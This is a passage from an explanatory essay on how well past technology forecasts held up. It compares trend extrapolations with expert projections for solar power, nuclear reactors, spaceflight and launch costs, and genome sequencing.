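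By 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for export at roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The same method gives a central forecast for 2025 of 25 cents and a 95% interval from 5 cents to $1.23. The export price was inside that interval, but the method gave only about a 6% chance of a price that low. Chinese makers had built too many factories, and many were selling at a loss. But American buyers, who had to pay tariffs, paid more than twice as much, which is close to the central forecast.

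Modules are only part of the cost of solar electricity. Using data to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that power from home solar systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. A developer won a contract in Dubai at 6 cents as early as 2014, but for a large desert plant. A rooftop system spreads the cost of wiring, labour and permits over far fewer panels. Farmer and Lafond note that these costs have fallen more slowly than module prices, so an accurate forecast of module prices could still mislead a homeowner about the cost of rooftop power.

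### Projections of solar deployment

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the best-known projections of how much solar capacity the world will install. The table compares several of them with the outcomes, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The outcomes for 2025 come from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) and PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

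| IEA publication | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook, 2009 | 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016; about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025 |
| Solar roadmap, before 2014 | 11% of world electricity in 2050 | Over 8% in 2025 |
| Solar roadmap, 2014, high-renewables scenario | 16% of world electricity in 2050 | Over 8% in 2025 |
| Medium-term forecast, October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW added in 2025 | 605 GW |
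| World Energy Outlook, 2025, current policies | Yearly additions stall near their 2024 level | 553 GW in 2024, 605 GW in 2025 |
| Medium-term forecast, November 2026 | 3,600 GW added from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet known |

In 2009, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that solar would take 21 years to achieve growth that took seven. The agency's forecast for 2025 was almost exact, but it was published with less than three months of the year left. *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (Hannam, 2026) describes a new book about the agency's consistent underestimates of solar.

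The agency replies that the scenarios in its Outlook are not forecasts. Each one works out what would follow from a stated set of policies, and governments often adopt different ones. This is a fair defence of the deployment figures, since subsidies in Europe and China did a great deal to create the market, but it works less well for costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined past cost projections from the agency and from academic models, using the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation. Even those costs were consistently too high, so weak policy assumptions can't be the whole explanation. The defence also doesn't cover the medium-term report, which the agency offers as a forecast.

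The newest medium-term forecast, like the old projections, keeps yearly additions near their current level on average. It puts new solar capacity at 3,600 GW over six years (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), or 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 level. The world would add 5,100 GW over the same period if yearly additions kept growing at about 10%, roughly their pace in 2025, and 9,300 GW if total capacity kept growing at its 2025 rate of 28%.

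The agency has specific reasons for expecting a plateau this time. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) mentions slowdowns in China and the United States, and the Outlook of 2025 cites the difficulty of integrating so much solar power into grids. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports a fall in additions for all renewables combined. Past errors like that of 2009 still justify expecting more solar growth than the agency forecasts, though probably not as much as the exponential trend implies.

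Extrapolating deployment would have erred in the other direction. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year and total energy's growth of 2.6%. Solar then supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, and the two trends took its share to 20% by 2027. For 2025, twelve years into the extrapolation, they imply a share of about 11%, more than three times the actual share of about 3%. The estimate of the actual share uses Farmer and Lafond's figure that power generation takes about 40% of primary energy. They offered the calculation without error bars, as a counterweight to claims that solar could not matter soon, and it was useful for that purpose.

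Wagenvoort instead forecasts solar output with an S-curve. The median forecast for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 2,800 in 2025, and the 90% interval is even wider than the one in the section on fitting trends. Such a wide interval is of little use to planners, but the IEA's record and the failed exponential suggest that a narrow one would understate the uncertainty.

### Statistical models against energy experts

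Much of climate policy relies on integrated assessment models, which look for the cheapest way to run the world economy within a climate target. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for the cost of installed solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projection had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, a system costs 77% of its original price if costs fall by 2.6% a year, 54% if they fall by 6%, and 20% if they fall by 15%.

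Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but their projections went wrong because modellers added limits to it, such as a floor below which the cost of solar could never fall and a cap on how fast anyone could install it. Some limit was needed, because a model that accounts in advance for how building panels makes them cheap will otherwise build an absurd number at once. But nobody had good evidence for where to set the limits, and actual costs fell below one floor after another. Every such limit pushed the projections towards expensive solar power.

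Way and colleagues used Wright's law without cost floors and added random shocks. In hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The method did worse for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and have a short, erratic cost history. As in earlier tests of Wright's law, the hindcasts used actual deployment.

The team then compared the costs of three futures for the world's energy system. Fossil fuels are nearly gone by 2050 in the Fast Transition and by about 2070 in the Slow Transition, while in the No Transition they continue to dominate. The Fast Transition had about an 80% chance of costing less than No Transition, with an expected saving of $5 trillion to $15 trillion even without counting climate damage. A future built mainly on nuclear power cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition.

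A few years of data now allow a partial check. Supply shortages pushed solar prices up in 2021, and Quartz's *is solar power getting cheaper* attributed the rise to polysilicon, the raw material of most cells. Prices then fell to new lows, so the downward trend in cost continued. Deployment, however, has slowed. Solar output had grown by 44% a year over the thirty years before the paper, and the Fast Transition assumed only a somewhat slower pace for the next decade. Output slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is about 26% a year. The world is probably behind the Fast Transition on solar, and the savings depend on keeping up with it. Way and colleagues said explicitly that they forecast costs for a given level of deployment, not deployment itself.

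Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model forecasts directly for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a future cost and a range around it. The model forecasts came from four statistical methods based on Moore's or Wright's law, starting from various past years. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, one of the research centres involved.

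This comparison is fairer than Mullins's comparison of trends and experts, because the models and the experts forecast the same quantities. It still favors the models, because the experts made their forecasts before the outcome, while the researchers ran the statistical methods afterwards, when everyone knew that exponential trends had done well in energy. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and all were scored in a single year, in a sector where the costs of several technologies were falling together. Meng and colleagues declined to conclude that models beat experts in general. The finding that experts' ranges were too narrow seems more likely to hold elsewhere, since it matches the overconfidence in older forecasts.

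Both methods also underestimated progress for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market changes had altered the whole sector, which amounts to a trend break that could not have appeared in past cost data.

Experts do update their forecasts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* found that specialists in 2020 expected future wind costs to be about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015. But a revision that large after five years means the earlier forecast was of little use for planning. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall within ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much.

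Fear of ridicule can't explain the nuclear forecasts, which were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. In both cases the experts departed from the recorded trend, expecting solar costs to fall more slowly than they had been falling and nuclear costs to stop rising. A judge could have noticed either departure at the time and asked for the reason.

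### A thousand reactors

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the actual number was just over 100.

Part of the error came from a second extrapolation, of electricity demand. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7% a year since the Second World War, doubling every ten years, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. At that rate, demand would have multiplied by 6.2 between 1973 and 2000. It actually grew by about 2.6% a year and roughly doubled, so the extrapolation was about three times too high. If demand had grown at 7% and nuclear power had won the same share of the market as it actually did, the country would have needed about 300 reactors. The rest of the error, another factor of three, came from power companies choosing other kinds of power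 station over reactors.

Someone judging the demand forecast could have checked what was driving the trend. For decades, larger and more efficient power stations had made electricity cheaper, and people bought more of it. Electricity stopped getting cheaper in the 1970s. Fuel prices jumped after the oil crisis of 1973, and the cost of building coal-fired stations, which had fallen for most of the century, began to rise in about 1980. Nuclear power was supposed to bring prices down again, but reactor costs rose and utilities passed them on to customers, giving them another reason to use less. The reactor forecast depended on high demand, which itself depended on cheap reactors, so the two forecasts were much less independent than they looked.

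Utilities lowered their demand forecasts year after year through the 1970s and still set them too high. The IEA later made the opposite error with solar, setting its forecasts too low. An unbiased forecaster should make revisions in both directions, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest bias. Someone evaluating the forecasts can see this pattern before the final outcome is known and adjust the next forecast accordingly.

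Long construction times made the demand error expensive. A utility that started building a reactor in 1973, to open ten years later, would have planned for nearly twice the 1973 demand. At 2.6% growth, demand would have risen by only 29%, leaving the utility with about 50% more capacity than it needed. Many utilities cancelled their orders, and others slowed construction down, which raised the cost further. For example, if a builder spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows all of it at 10% a year, the debt on opening day is about $1.3 billion if the work takes five years and about $1.9 billion if it takes twelve.

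Costs also rose because regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. Utilities ordered larger reactors before anyone had much experience with the previous size, and few American plants were exact copies of an earlier one. How much each factor contributed is still disputed. Farmer and Lafond find that nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide, so American regulation cannot be the whole explanation, although other countries tightened their rules too.

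In 1970 the cost record for nuclear power was too thin to give much warning. Few large reactors were running, and manufacturers had sold several of the early ones at a fixed price and a loss to win customers. By 1980 the evidence was much better, and a forecaster who looked at costs would have seen them climbing. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast made that year from the growth of nuclear production alone would still have been very optimistic.

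### What separates the successes from the failures

Several explanations for falling costs each sound convincing when applied to solar panels alone. The next table adds four other technologies. Its growth rates and most of its cost trends come from Way and colleagues.

| Technology | Typical unit | Deployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Small, identical, factory-made | Up 44% a year for 30 years | Down about 10% a year |
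| Wind turbines | Large, made in series | Up 23% a year for 30 years | Down, at a rate near 10% a year |
| US reactors | Very large, mostly one-off | Rapid growth in the 1970s, then a plateau | Up two- to threefold |
| Coal-fired power stations | Very large, built on site | Growth for most of the 20th century | Down until about 1980, then up |
| Carbon capture | Large, built on site | In commercial use for 50 years | No decline |

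Unit size is an explanation that fits most of the rows. Making small things in large numbers gives a manufacturer more chances to learn. At 400 watts per panel, the world's solar capacity is about seven billion panels, or nearly 33 doublings from the first one. Building the first hundred American reactors took fewer than seven doublings. A firm can also test a new panel design in weeks, and a bad batch won't bankrupt it. But coal-fired power stations got cheaper for decades even though they were enormous. Way and colleagues found that modularity, the degree to which a technology consists of small repeated units, explains only a small fraction of the differences in progress.

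*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small-unit technologies such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread faster than large plants because each purchase is a small risk. It also describes their growth as especially hard to project, since it depends on local conditions and many separate buyers. Cost forecasts for small-unit technologies may therefore deserve more trust than those for large plants, but deployment forecasts may deserve less.

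A related method might have helped someone judging a trend in advance. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts about the complexity of a technology's design and how much each installation had to be customised, but not about cost. They then estimated the likely rate of cost decline from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Experts can probably judge complexity better than future prices. However, the test covered only three technologies, and the experts rated them after the solar boom, so knowing which had succeeded may have influenced their ratings.

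Government support does not distinguish solar power from nuclear power either, since both received plenty of it. The support may have had different effects, because solar subsidies paid many competing factories for output, while a nuclear programme committed a few utilities to projects lasting ten years or more. Demand helps explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, but not why the plants already under construction cost so much.

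Splitting a cost into its parts gives a firmer answer for coal. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if the power station were free, the electricity would still cost 40% as much as before. Farmer and Lafond calculate that even doubling efficiency, from one-third to two-thirds, would only halve the fuel needed. By comparison, solar modules halve in price about every seven years. A forecaster in 1980 could have concluded from this arithmetic that coal power had little room left to improve, whatever its past trend. Solar power needs no fuel, though Gambhir (2021) warns that material shortages and limits on efficiency could eventually slow its progress too.

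### Does production make things cheaper?

Anyone who uses Wright's law to predict the effect of a subsidy assumes that production causes costs to fall. But more production doesn't always lower costs. Utilities built many nuclear reactors, and costs rose. Way and colleagues accept that experience doesn't lower costs directly. They use it as a stand-in for factors that do, such as research and effort, which are harder to measure.

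Solar data can't settle the question, for the reason Sahal gave. World capacity grew from roughly 140 GW in 2013 to about twenty times that in 2025, or 4.3 doublings. With a 23% fall in price per doubling, Wright's law predicts a module price of about 26 cents for 2025, in 2013 dollars, and Moore's law predicts 25 cents. The export price was about 7 cents, so both predictions were too high by almost the same amount.

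The Second World War is a better test, because governments ordered aircraft and ships for reasons that had little to do with falling prices. In a 2022 study of American military production during the war, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a trend independent of production. Wartime factories differ from solar factories in many ways, but an even split is a sensible starting point without better evidence.

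Even when forecasters know how much production lowers costs, they can err in deciding whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* shows that equally defensible models of electrolyser costs give very different results with the same learning rate. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, and world production doubles while one country's stays flat. That country's costs fall by 20% if its firms learn from production everywhere, but not at all if they learn only from their own factories. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* distinguishes between the gains from making more units and the gains from making each unit larger. Only the first can continue once units reach their maximum practical size.

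Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Way and colleagues repeated their analysis with Moore's law, and the Fast Transition still came out cheapest. The choice of law matters more for a forecast of solar prices. If the IEA is right and the world adds 3,600 GW by 2031, total capacity will grow by a factor of 2.3, much more slowly than before. Wright's law then predicts that modules will get 27% cheaper over the six years, while Moore's law, at 10% a year, predicts 45%. This would be the first time in decades that the two laws gave clearly different predictions for solar power. But the predictions differ by a factor of only 1.3, and one standard deviation for a six-year forecast of module prices is a factor of about 1.7, so the actual price in 2031 probably wouldn't settle which law is right.

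## Space travel and the limits set by money and physics

An exponential trend continues only while someone pays for the next step and physics allows it. Crewed spaceflight met both conditions in 1961. By the mid-1970s, the US government, its main funder, had cut spending by more than half after inflation, and crews had already travelled about as fast as chemical rockets could practically take them.

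### The speed curve

In the 1950s and early 1960s, some forecasters plotted the speed of the fastest vehicle of each period and extended the line. The best-known example is *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine. The table uses some of Stine's data, with standard values for Mach 2 and orbital speed.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (mph) | Average growth since the row above |
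|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | |
| 1905 | Train | 128 | 0.04% a year |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 | 4% a year |
| 1952 | Aeroplane at Mach 2 | 1,300 | 7% a year |
| 1961 | Crewed spacecraft in orbit | 17,500 | 33% a year |

Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle got faster for a while and then levelled off, but a faster kind always took over. The growth rate of the combined speed curve kept rising as a result, making the curve hyperbolic. Stine's extrapolation reached "near-infinite speeds" by 1982. Even a plain exponential at 33% a year would have passed the speed of light by about 1998.

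The curve did have an early success. Stine reports that Air Force researchers drew one in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth shortly afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped in January 1959. The only evidence for this forecast is Stine's account, written after the events. If it is accurate, the curve did much better than the scientists whom Look magazine consulted just after Sputnik, who expected the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. But when Look asked again in January 1960, the experts knew which rockets were under construction, and they correctly predicted a crew in orbit by the end of 1961 and a Moon landing between 1967 and 1969.

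Stine's curve joined several kinds of vehicle into a trend that none of them followed alone. A curve can legitimately switch from one vehicle to another when both do the same job, as when airliners replaced trains for crossing a continent. But the last points on Stine's curve were military jets and rockets derived from missiles, which governments built for reasons unrelated to passenger travel. Most airliners today fly no faster than those of 1960. The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, dismissed Stine's result as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories".

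For the curve to continue, somebody also had to invent another kind of vehicle. Stine did not know what it would be, but he concluded from the curve that a breakthrough must be coming. Moore's forecasts for chips, by contrast, were based on next steps that were already known.

### Checking the physics

A forecaster can check a trend against physics by working out how much more fuel, energy or material each further step requires. A rocket gains speed by expelling exhaust, and the standard rocket equation gives

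R = e^(v/u)

where v is the speed gained, u is the speed of the exhaust, and R is the mass of the fuelled rocket divided by the mass left when the fuel has gone. With chemical fuels, u is at most about 10,000 mph. Escaping the Earth takes about 25,000 mph, so R is about 12, ignoring gravity and air resistance. At 50,000 mph it is about 150, and at 100,000 mph about 22,000. Each doubling of speed squares the ratio, so a ten-tonne craft would need a 220,000-tonne rocket to reach 100,000 mph. The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, weighed about 3,000 tonnes.

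Other engines could do better, but close to the speed of light the energy becomes prohibitive. Broderick pointed out that a 100-ton starship at 99.99% of that speed would carry the energy of more than a hundred million megatons of TNT. Another of Stine's curves projected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. Stine's two forecasts were consistent with each other, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. To find it, a forecaster had to compare at least one of them with a physical limit, as engineers could have done for clock speed.

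The crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at about 24,800 mph in 1969, and no crew has gone much faster since. An uncrewed probe has passed the Sun at about 430,000 mph, but it gained most of that speed by falling towards the Sun. The Technium describes a later graph by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, that shows top speed levelling off. Whitesides noted that if top speed started growing at its old rate again, people could reach the speed of light by 2060.

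### When the Apollo money stopped

Spending drove much of the last part of the speed curve. NASA, the American space agency, spent about $0.7 billion in 1961 and $5.9 billion in 1966, which is three doublings in five years. By then it was using 4.4% of the federal budget. A forecaster can calculate how long the payer could sustain such growth:

doublings left = log₂(1 / share of the payer's budget)

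NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966. After 4.5 doublings, its spending would have equaled that year's entire budget, which would have happened by about 1974 at the growth rate of the early 1960s. Instead, NASA's share never rose above its 1966 level.

Congress had funded the Moon program to beat the Soviet Union, a reason that would no longer apply once Americans had landed. NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because engineers had to build the rockets before astronauts could fly them. By 1974 it had fallen to $3.3 billion, more than 60% below the peak after inflation. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for the rest of the century. A forecaster who looked only at achievements would have seen a trend at its height in 1969, when the budget was already falling.

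Launch costs stalled soon afterwards. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* (2026) summarises data on 4,405 launches compiled by the economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 by the early 1970s, then stayed there until the early 1990s. An exponential curve drawn through the 1960 and 1972 costs would have predicted about $2,200 for 1990, about a ninth of the actual cost. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) reports that experts expected even lower costs, of $400–600 by the 1980s.

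The end of Apollo can't fully explain why launch costs stopped falling, because the world made 1,231 launches in the 1970s, more than in any other decade of the twentieth century. If experience alone lowered costs, they should have kept falling. Terzi argues in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (2026) that Cold War governments used their own rockets whatever the cost. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the payer wants as well as how much they will spend.

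### The Space Shuttle's missing flights

NASA designed the Space Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap by reusing most of the vehicle. In 1969 the agency's head of human spaceflight, George Mueller, set a cost goal that *The Space Shuttle Decision* converts to $1 million to $2.5 million per flight. For the 50,000-pound payload planned at the time, that is $44 to $110 a kilogram, or very roughly $200 to $550 in 2010 dollars.

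The estimates became less extreme as the design developed but still assumed frequent flights. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, a study for NASA, examined programmes of 514 and 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 43 to 52 a year. Costs ranged from $4.5 million to more than $15 million per flight, depending on the design. They calculated that the Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year. That rate seemed safe because American space activity in the late 1960s had been equivalent to about 61 Shuttle flights a year. They thus treated Apollo-era activity as normal, even though they considered only uncrewed missions.

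The Shuttle had made fewer than 40 flights by the end of 1990, about 7% of the number in the smaller programme. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) put the average cost per flight from 1982 to 2010 at about $1.2 billion, or $1.5 billion including development, in 2010 dollars.

The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. told Michigan Public (2011) that NASA had talked of 48 shuttle flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each. At that price, 48 flights would have cost about $3.2 billion a year in 2010 dollars. From 1991 to 2010, NASA spent $4.7 billion a year, about 1.5 times as much, and flew 4.7 times a year, about a tenth as often. The comparison is imperfect because marginal cost excludes fixed costs.

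Because those expenses were fixed, the cost per flight depended mainly on how often the Shuttle flew. By Pielke's yearly figures, spending was $5.6 billion in 1985, when the Shuttle flew nine times, or about $630 million per flight. In 1988, spending was $5.5 billion and the Shuttle flew twice, at about $2.8 billion per flight. Engineers needed months to inspect and repair the heat shield and engines between flights, and two fatal accidents each grounded the fleet for more than two years. Mueller had said in 1969 that building a heat shield that needed little repair and checking the vehicle quickly between flights were unsolved problems.

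*The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011) defends the early estimates, noting that reports to Congress gave a range of $15 million to $30 million per flight and stated the flight rates it depended on. That makes the forecast more honest, but a reader still had to judge whether 24 flights a year was realistic. By 1992 Pielke and Radford Byerly had better evidence, and used eight years of flights to predict a cost of about $800 million per flight over the next twenty years. The actual cost was about $1 billion, well inside their range. They overestimated both the flight rate and the annual cost, so the errors partly cancelled.

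### Launch prices and the forecasts for Starship

In this table, the price for an individual rocket assumes a full load, while the world average reflects the rockets actually used. The figures are in dollars of various years between 2015 and 2024, but the effect of inflation is small compared with the differences between rows.

| Period | Cost per kilogram | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
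| 1960 | $87,000 | World average |
| 1969 | $5,200 | Largest rockets, such as the Saturn V |
| Early 1970s to early 1990s | About $20,000 | World average |
| 1981–2011 | About $62,000 | Space Shuttle |
| 2010 | $2,700 | SpaceX's Falcon 9 |
| 2018 | $1,400 | SpaceX's Falcon Heavy |
| 2025 | $3,868 | World average |

The Saturn V cost less per kilogram than most rockets of the next forty years, but only for customers with more than a hundred tonnes to launch, and there were none after Apollo.

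SpaceX cut launch prices sharply with the Falcon 9, but reuse can't explain the first drop. The rocket was already cheap in 2010, and SpaceX did not refly a booster, the large first stage, until 2017. The Shuttle was also reusable, yet it cost far more. Reuse saves money when repairs are cheap and flights are frequent, and SpaceX created much of its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink internet satellites. The company says it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

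Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is meant to be fully reusable. In September 2019 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. Forecasts made closer to the event were more accurate, as the table shows. The first forecast in the table comes from *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* (2026), and most of the others come from Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026).

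| Forecast made | Forecast | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Payloads to orbit from the second half of 2026 | Achieved on 28 September |
| Early August 2026 | Attempt to catch the upper stage on Flight 14, at the end of August | Flight 14 flew a month late, without an attempt |
| September 2026 | 50–60% chance of a catch on Flight 15 | Caught on 14 November |
| September 2026 | Refly both stages by early 2027 | Open |
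| September 2026 | Full reuse with rapid reflight in 2027 | Open |

CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) describes the November catch as the first recovery of a Starship from orbit. The booster exploded on the same flight, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026), so SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages from one orbital mission.

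Cost forecasts remain much less certain than these milestones. The analyst Tim Farrar estimates in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) that without full reuse a Starship launch may cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram. According to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), customer prices of $200 a kilogram or less are plausible by the mid-2030s. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) finds that $30 a kilogram is feasible within thirty years if about eight launches a day each carry 150 tonnes. That is 438,000 tonnes a year, about 90 times what the world launched in 2025.

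Physics permits prices far below today's. *The cost of launching missiles decreased by 96% with 1960 year* estimates that fuel sets a floor of about $10–20 a kilogram, so the 2025 average could halve seven times before reaching it. It is less clear who will buy so many launches. According to the 2025 forecast, sustained growth is unlikely without large satellite networks owned by companies other than SpaceX. The forecast includes AI data centres in orbit as one possible source of demand, but they would need both cheap launches and continued spending on AI. The Shuttle forecast had the same circularity, since low costs depended on frequent flights, which customers would book only if costs were low. SpaceX is in a stronger position than NASA was, because it already launches often and Starlink gives it a use for the capacity.

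Terzi and Nicoli forecast that the world average cost will fall to $1,569 by 2030 and $273 by 2040. They found that costs have fallen by 21.2% for each doubling of the total payload ever launched. At that rate, reaching $1,569 would take 3.8 doublings, a 14-fold rise in five years. But their forecast of yearly launches implies only about 36,000 more tonnes by 2030. That would be a 14-fold rise only if the world had previously launched no more than about 2,800 tonnes, and it launched 4,900 in 2025 alone. The cost forecast must therefore assume that costs fall by more than 21.2% per doubling. The University of Cambridge also reports a rate of 44% since 1989, compared with 17% before, and at 44% the forecast would require only a threefold rise. The forecast thus depends heavily on treating the period since 1989 as normal. Terzi warns that forecasting is very hard when a trend may be breaking.

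### An exponential law for spacecraft

Cost is only one way to measure progress in space. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) looked for a simple metric with a useful trend. The launch mass of missions to other bodies had changed little or not at all over time, so they chose lifespan, the time a craft sent to explore the Moon, a planet or another body kept working. They found that it had doubled every seven years.

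The result depends heavily on the sample. Most of the improvement came before the 1990s, and for NASA missions since then the doubling time is 17 years. For craft that stop working in 2050, the original trend gives a lifespan of about 240 years and the recent NASA trend gives about 24. The doubling time for Earth satellites is 15 years, but that figure mostly measures when satellites fell back into the atmosphere, which may be long after they stopped working. Choosing a metric because it has a trend also makes the trend weaker evidence, since an analyst who tries enough metrics will probably find one that rises.

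Berleant and colleagues grouped craft by the year they stopped working, which causes a further problem. They did this because grouping by launch year would have made recent craft look short-lived, since the durable ones are still working. But a craft that failed in 1961 could have lasted only a few years, while one that failed in 2018 could have lasted almost sixty. The longest possible lifespan therefore rises every year, even if engineers learn nothing. If the seven-year trend continued, a typical craft that stopped working in 2039 would have lasted about 84 years, so it would have been launched two years before Sputnik. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, would handle unfinished lifespans better.

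## Biotechnology and the gap between falling costs and results

The estimated cost of sequencing a human genome, which means reading the order of its three billion DNA letters, fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $560 in 2022, one of the fastest declines of any technology. Many forecasters expected better medicine to follow soon. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory methods became far cheaper. Before predicting better results from a cheaper input, a forecaster needs to check that the input's cost was limiting those results.

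### The price of a genome

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), collected cost data from the sequencing centres it funded. In its data, sequencing costs fell in three stages.

| Period | Cost per genome | Total fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
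| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14-fold | 34 months |

The break came when the centres replaced Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project, with machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute left the new machines out of the cost series until 2008. The sequencing company Illumina (2025) dates the new method to 2005, so a forecaster who followed the machines as well as the costs would have had some warning.

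Most of these figures are estimates. NHGRI multiplied the cost of reading a million letters by 3,000, for the 3 billion letters in a genome, and then by the number of times a laboratory must read each stretch to get a reliable result. That number was 6 for the long fragments of the old method and 30 for the short fragments of the new one. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per million letters fell about 4,400-fold. This was nearly five times as much as the cost per genome, which fell less because the new method required more readings. Someone who extrapolated from the cost per million letters would have overestimated the progress towards a usable genome.

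### Forecasts before, during and after the break

NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002), the summary of a workshop, reports that sequencing costs had fallen along a straight line on a logarithmic plot since 1990. Participants thought costs could fall a hundredfold in the next five years. Two years later, NHGRI awarded more than $38 million to teams developing new methods, with targets of $100,000 per genome within five years and $1,000 in about ten (NHGRI 2004).

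Several later forecasts came from people in the industry. Bioethics Today's *Bargain Basement Genome* describes a $100 target at the equipment maker Applied Biosystems, and the inventor Jonathan Rothberg predicted that his company's machines would reach $1,000 per genome in 2013. In Business Insider's *Soon, It Will Cost Less To Sequence A Genome Than To Flush* (2014), Raymond McAuley of Singularity University, a Californian training company, predicted that sequencing a genome would cost pennies.

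| Forecast made | Forecast | NHGRI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, workshop | Hundredfold fall possible in five years | Ninefold by October 2007, hundredfold by October 2008 |
| 2004, NHGRI | $100,000 within five years | $70,333 in October 2009 |
| 2004, NIH | $1,000 in about ten years | $5,731 in October 2014, below $1,000 in 2019 |
| About 2008, Applied Biosystems | $100 by 2012 | $6,618 in October 2012 |
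| 2011, Rothberg | $1,000 in 2013 | $5,096 in October 2013 |
| 2014, McAuley | Pennies as soon as 2020 | $645 in November 2020 |

The $100,000 target was the most accurate, and it departed from the trend. Costs had fallen about a hundredfold in the previous decade. At that rate, they would have fallen tenfold in five years, to nearly $2 million. NHGRI expected a much larger fall because it knew of specific new methods and was paying for their development. One of the companies it funded, 454 Life Sciences, made the machines behind the January 2008 figure. The workshop's participants had also known of promising methods, but their forecast was about a year too early.

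The $1,000 target was met on time or missed by five years, depending on whose cost figure is used. In January 2014, Business Insider put the cost at just under $1,000, while NHGRI's figure was $4,008. NHGRI counts labour, equipment and overheads, which a manufacturer's price may omit.

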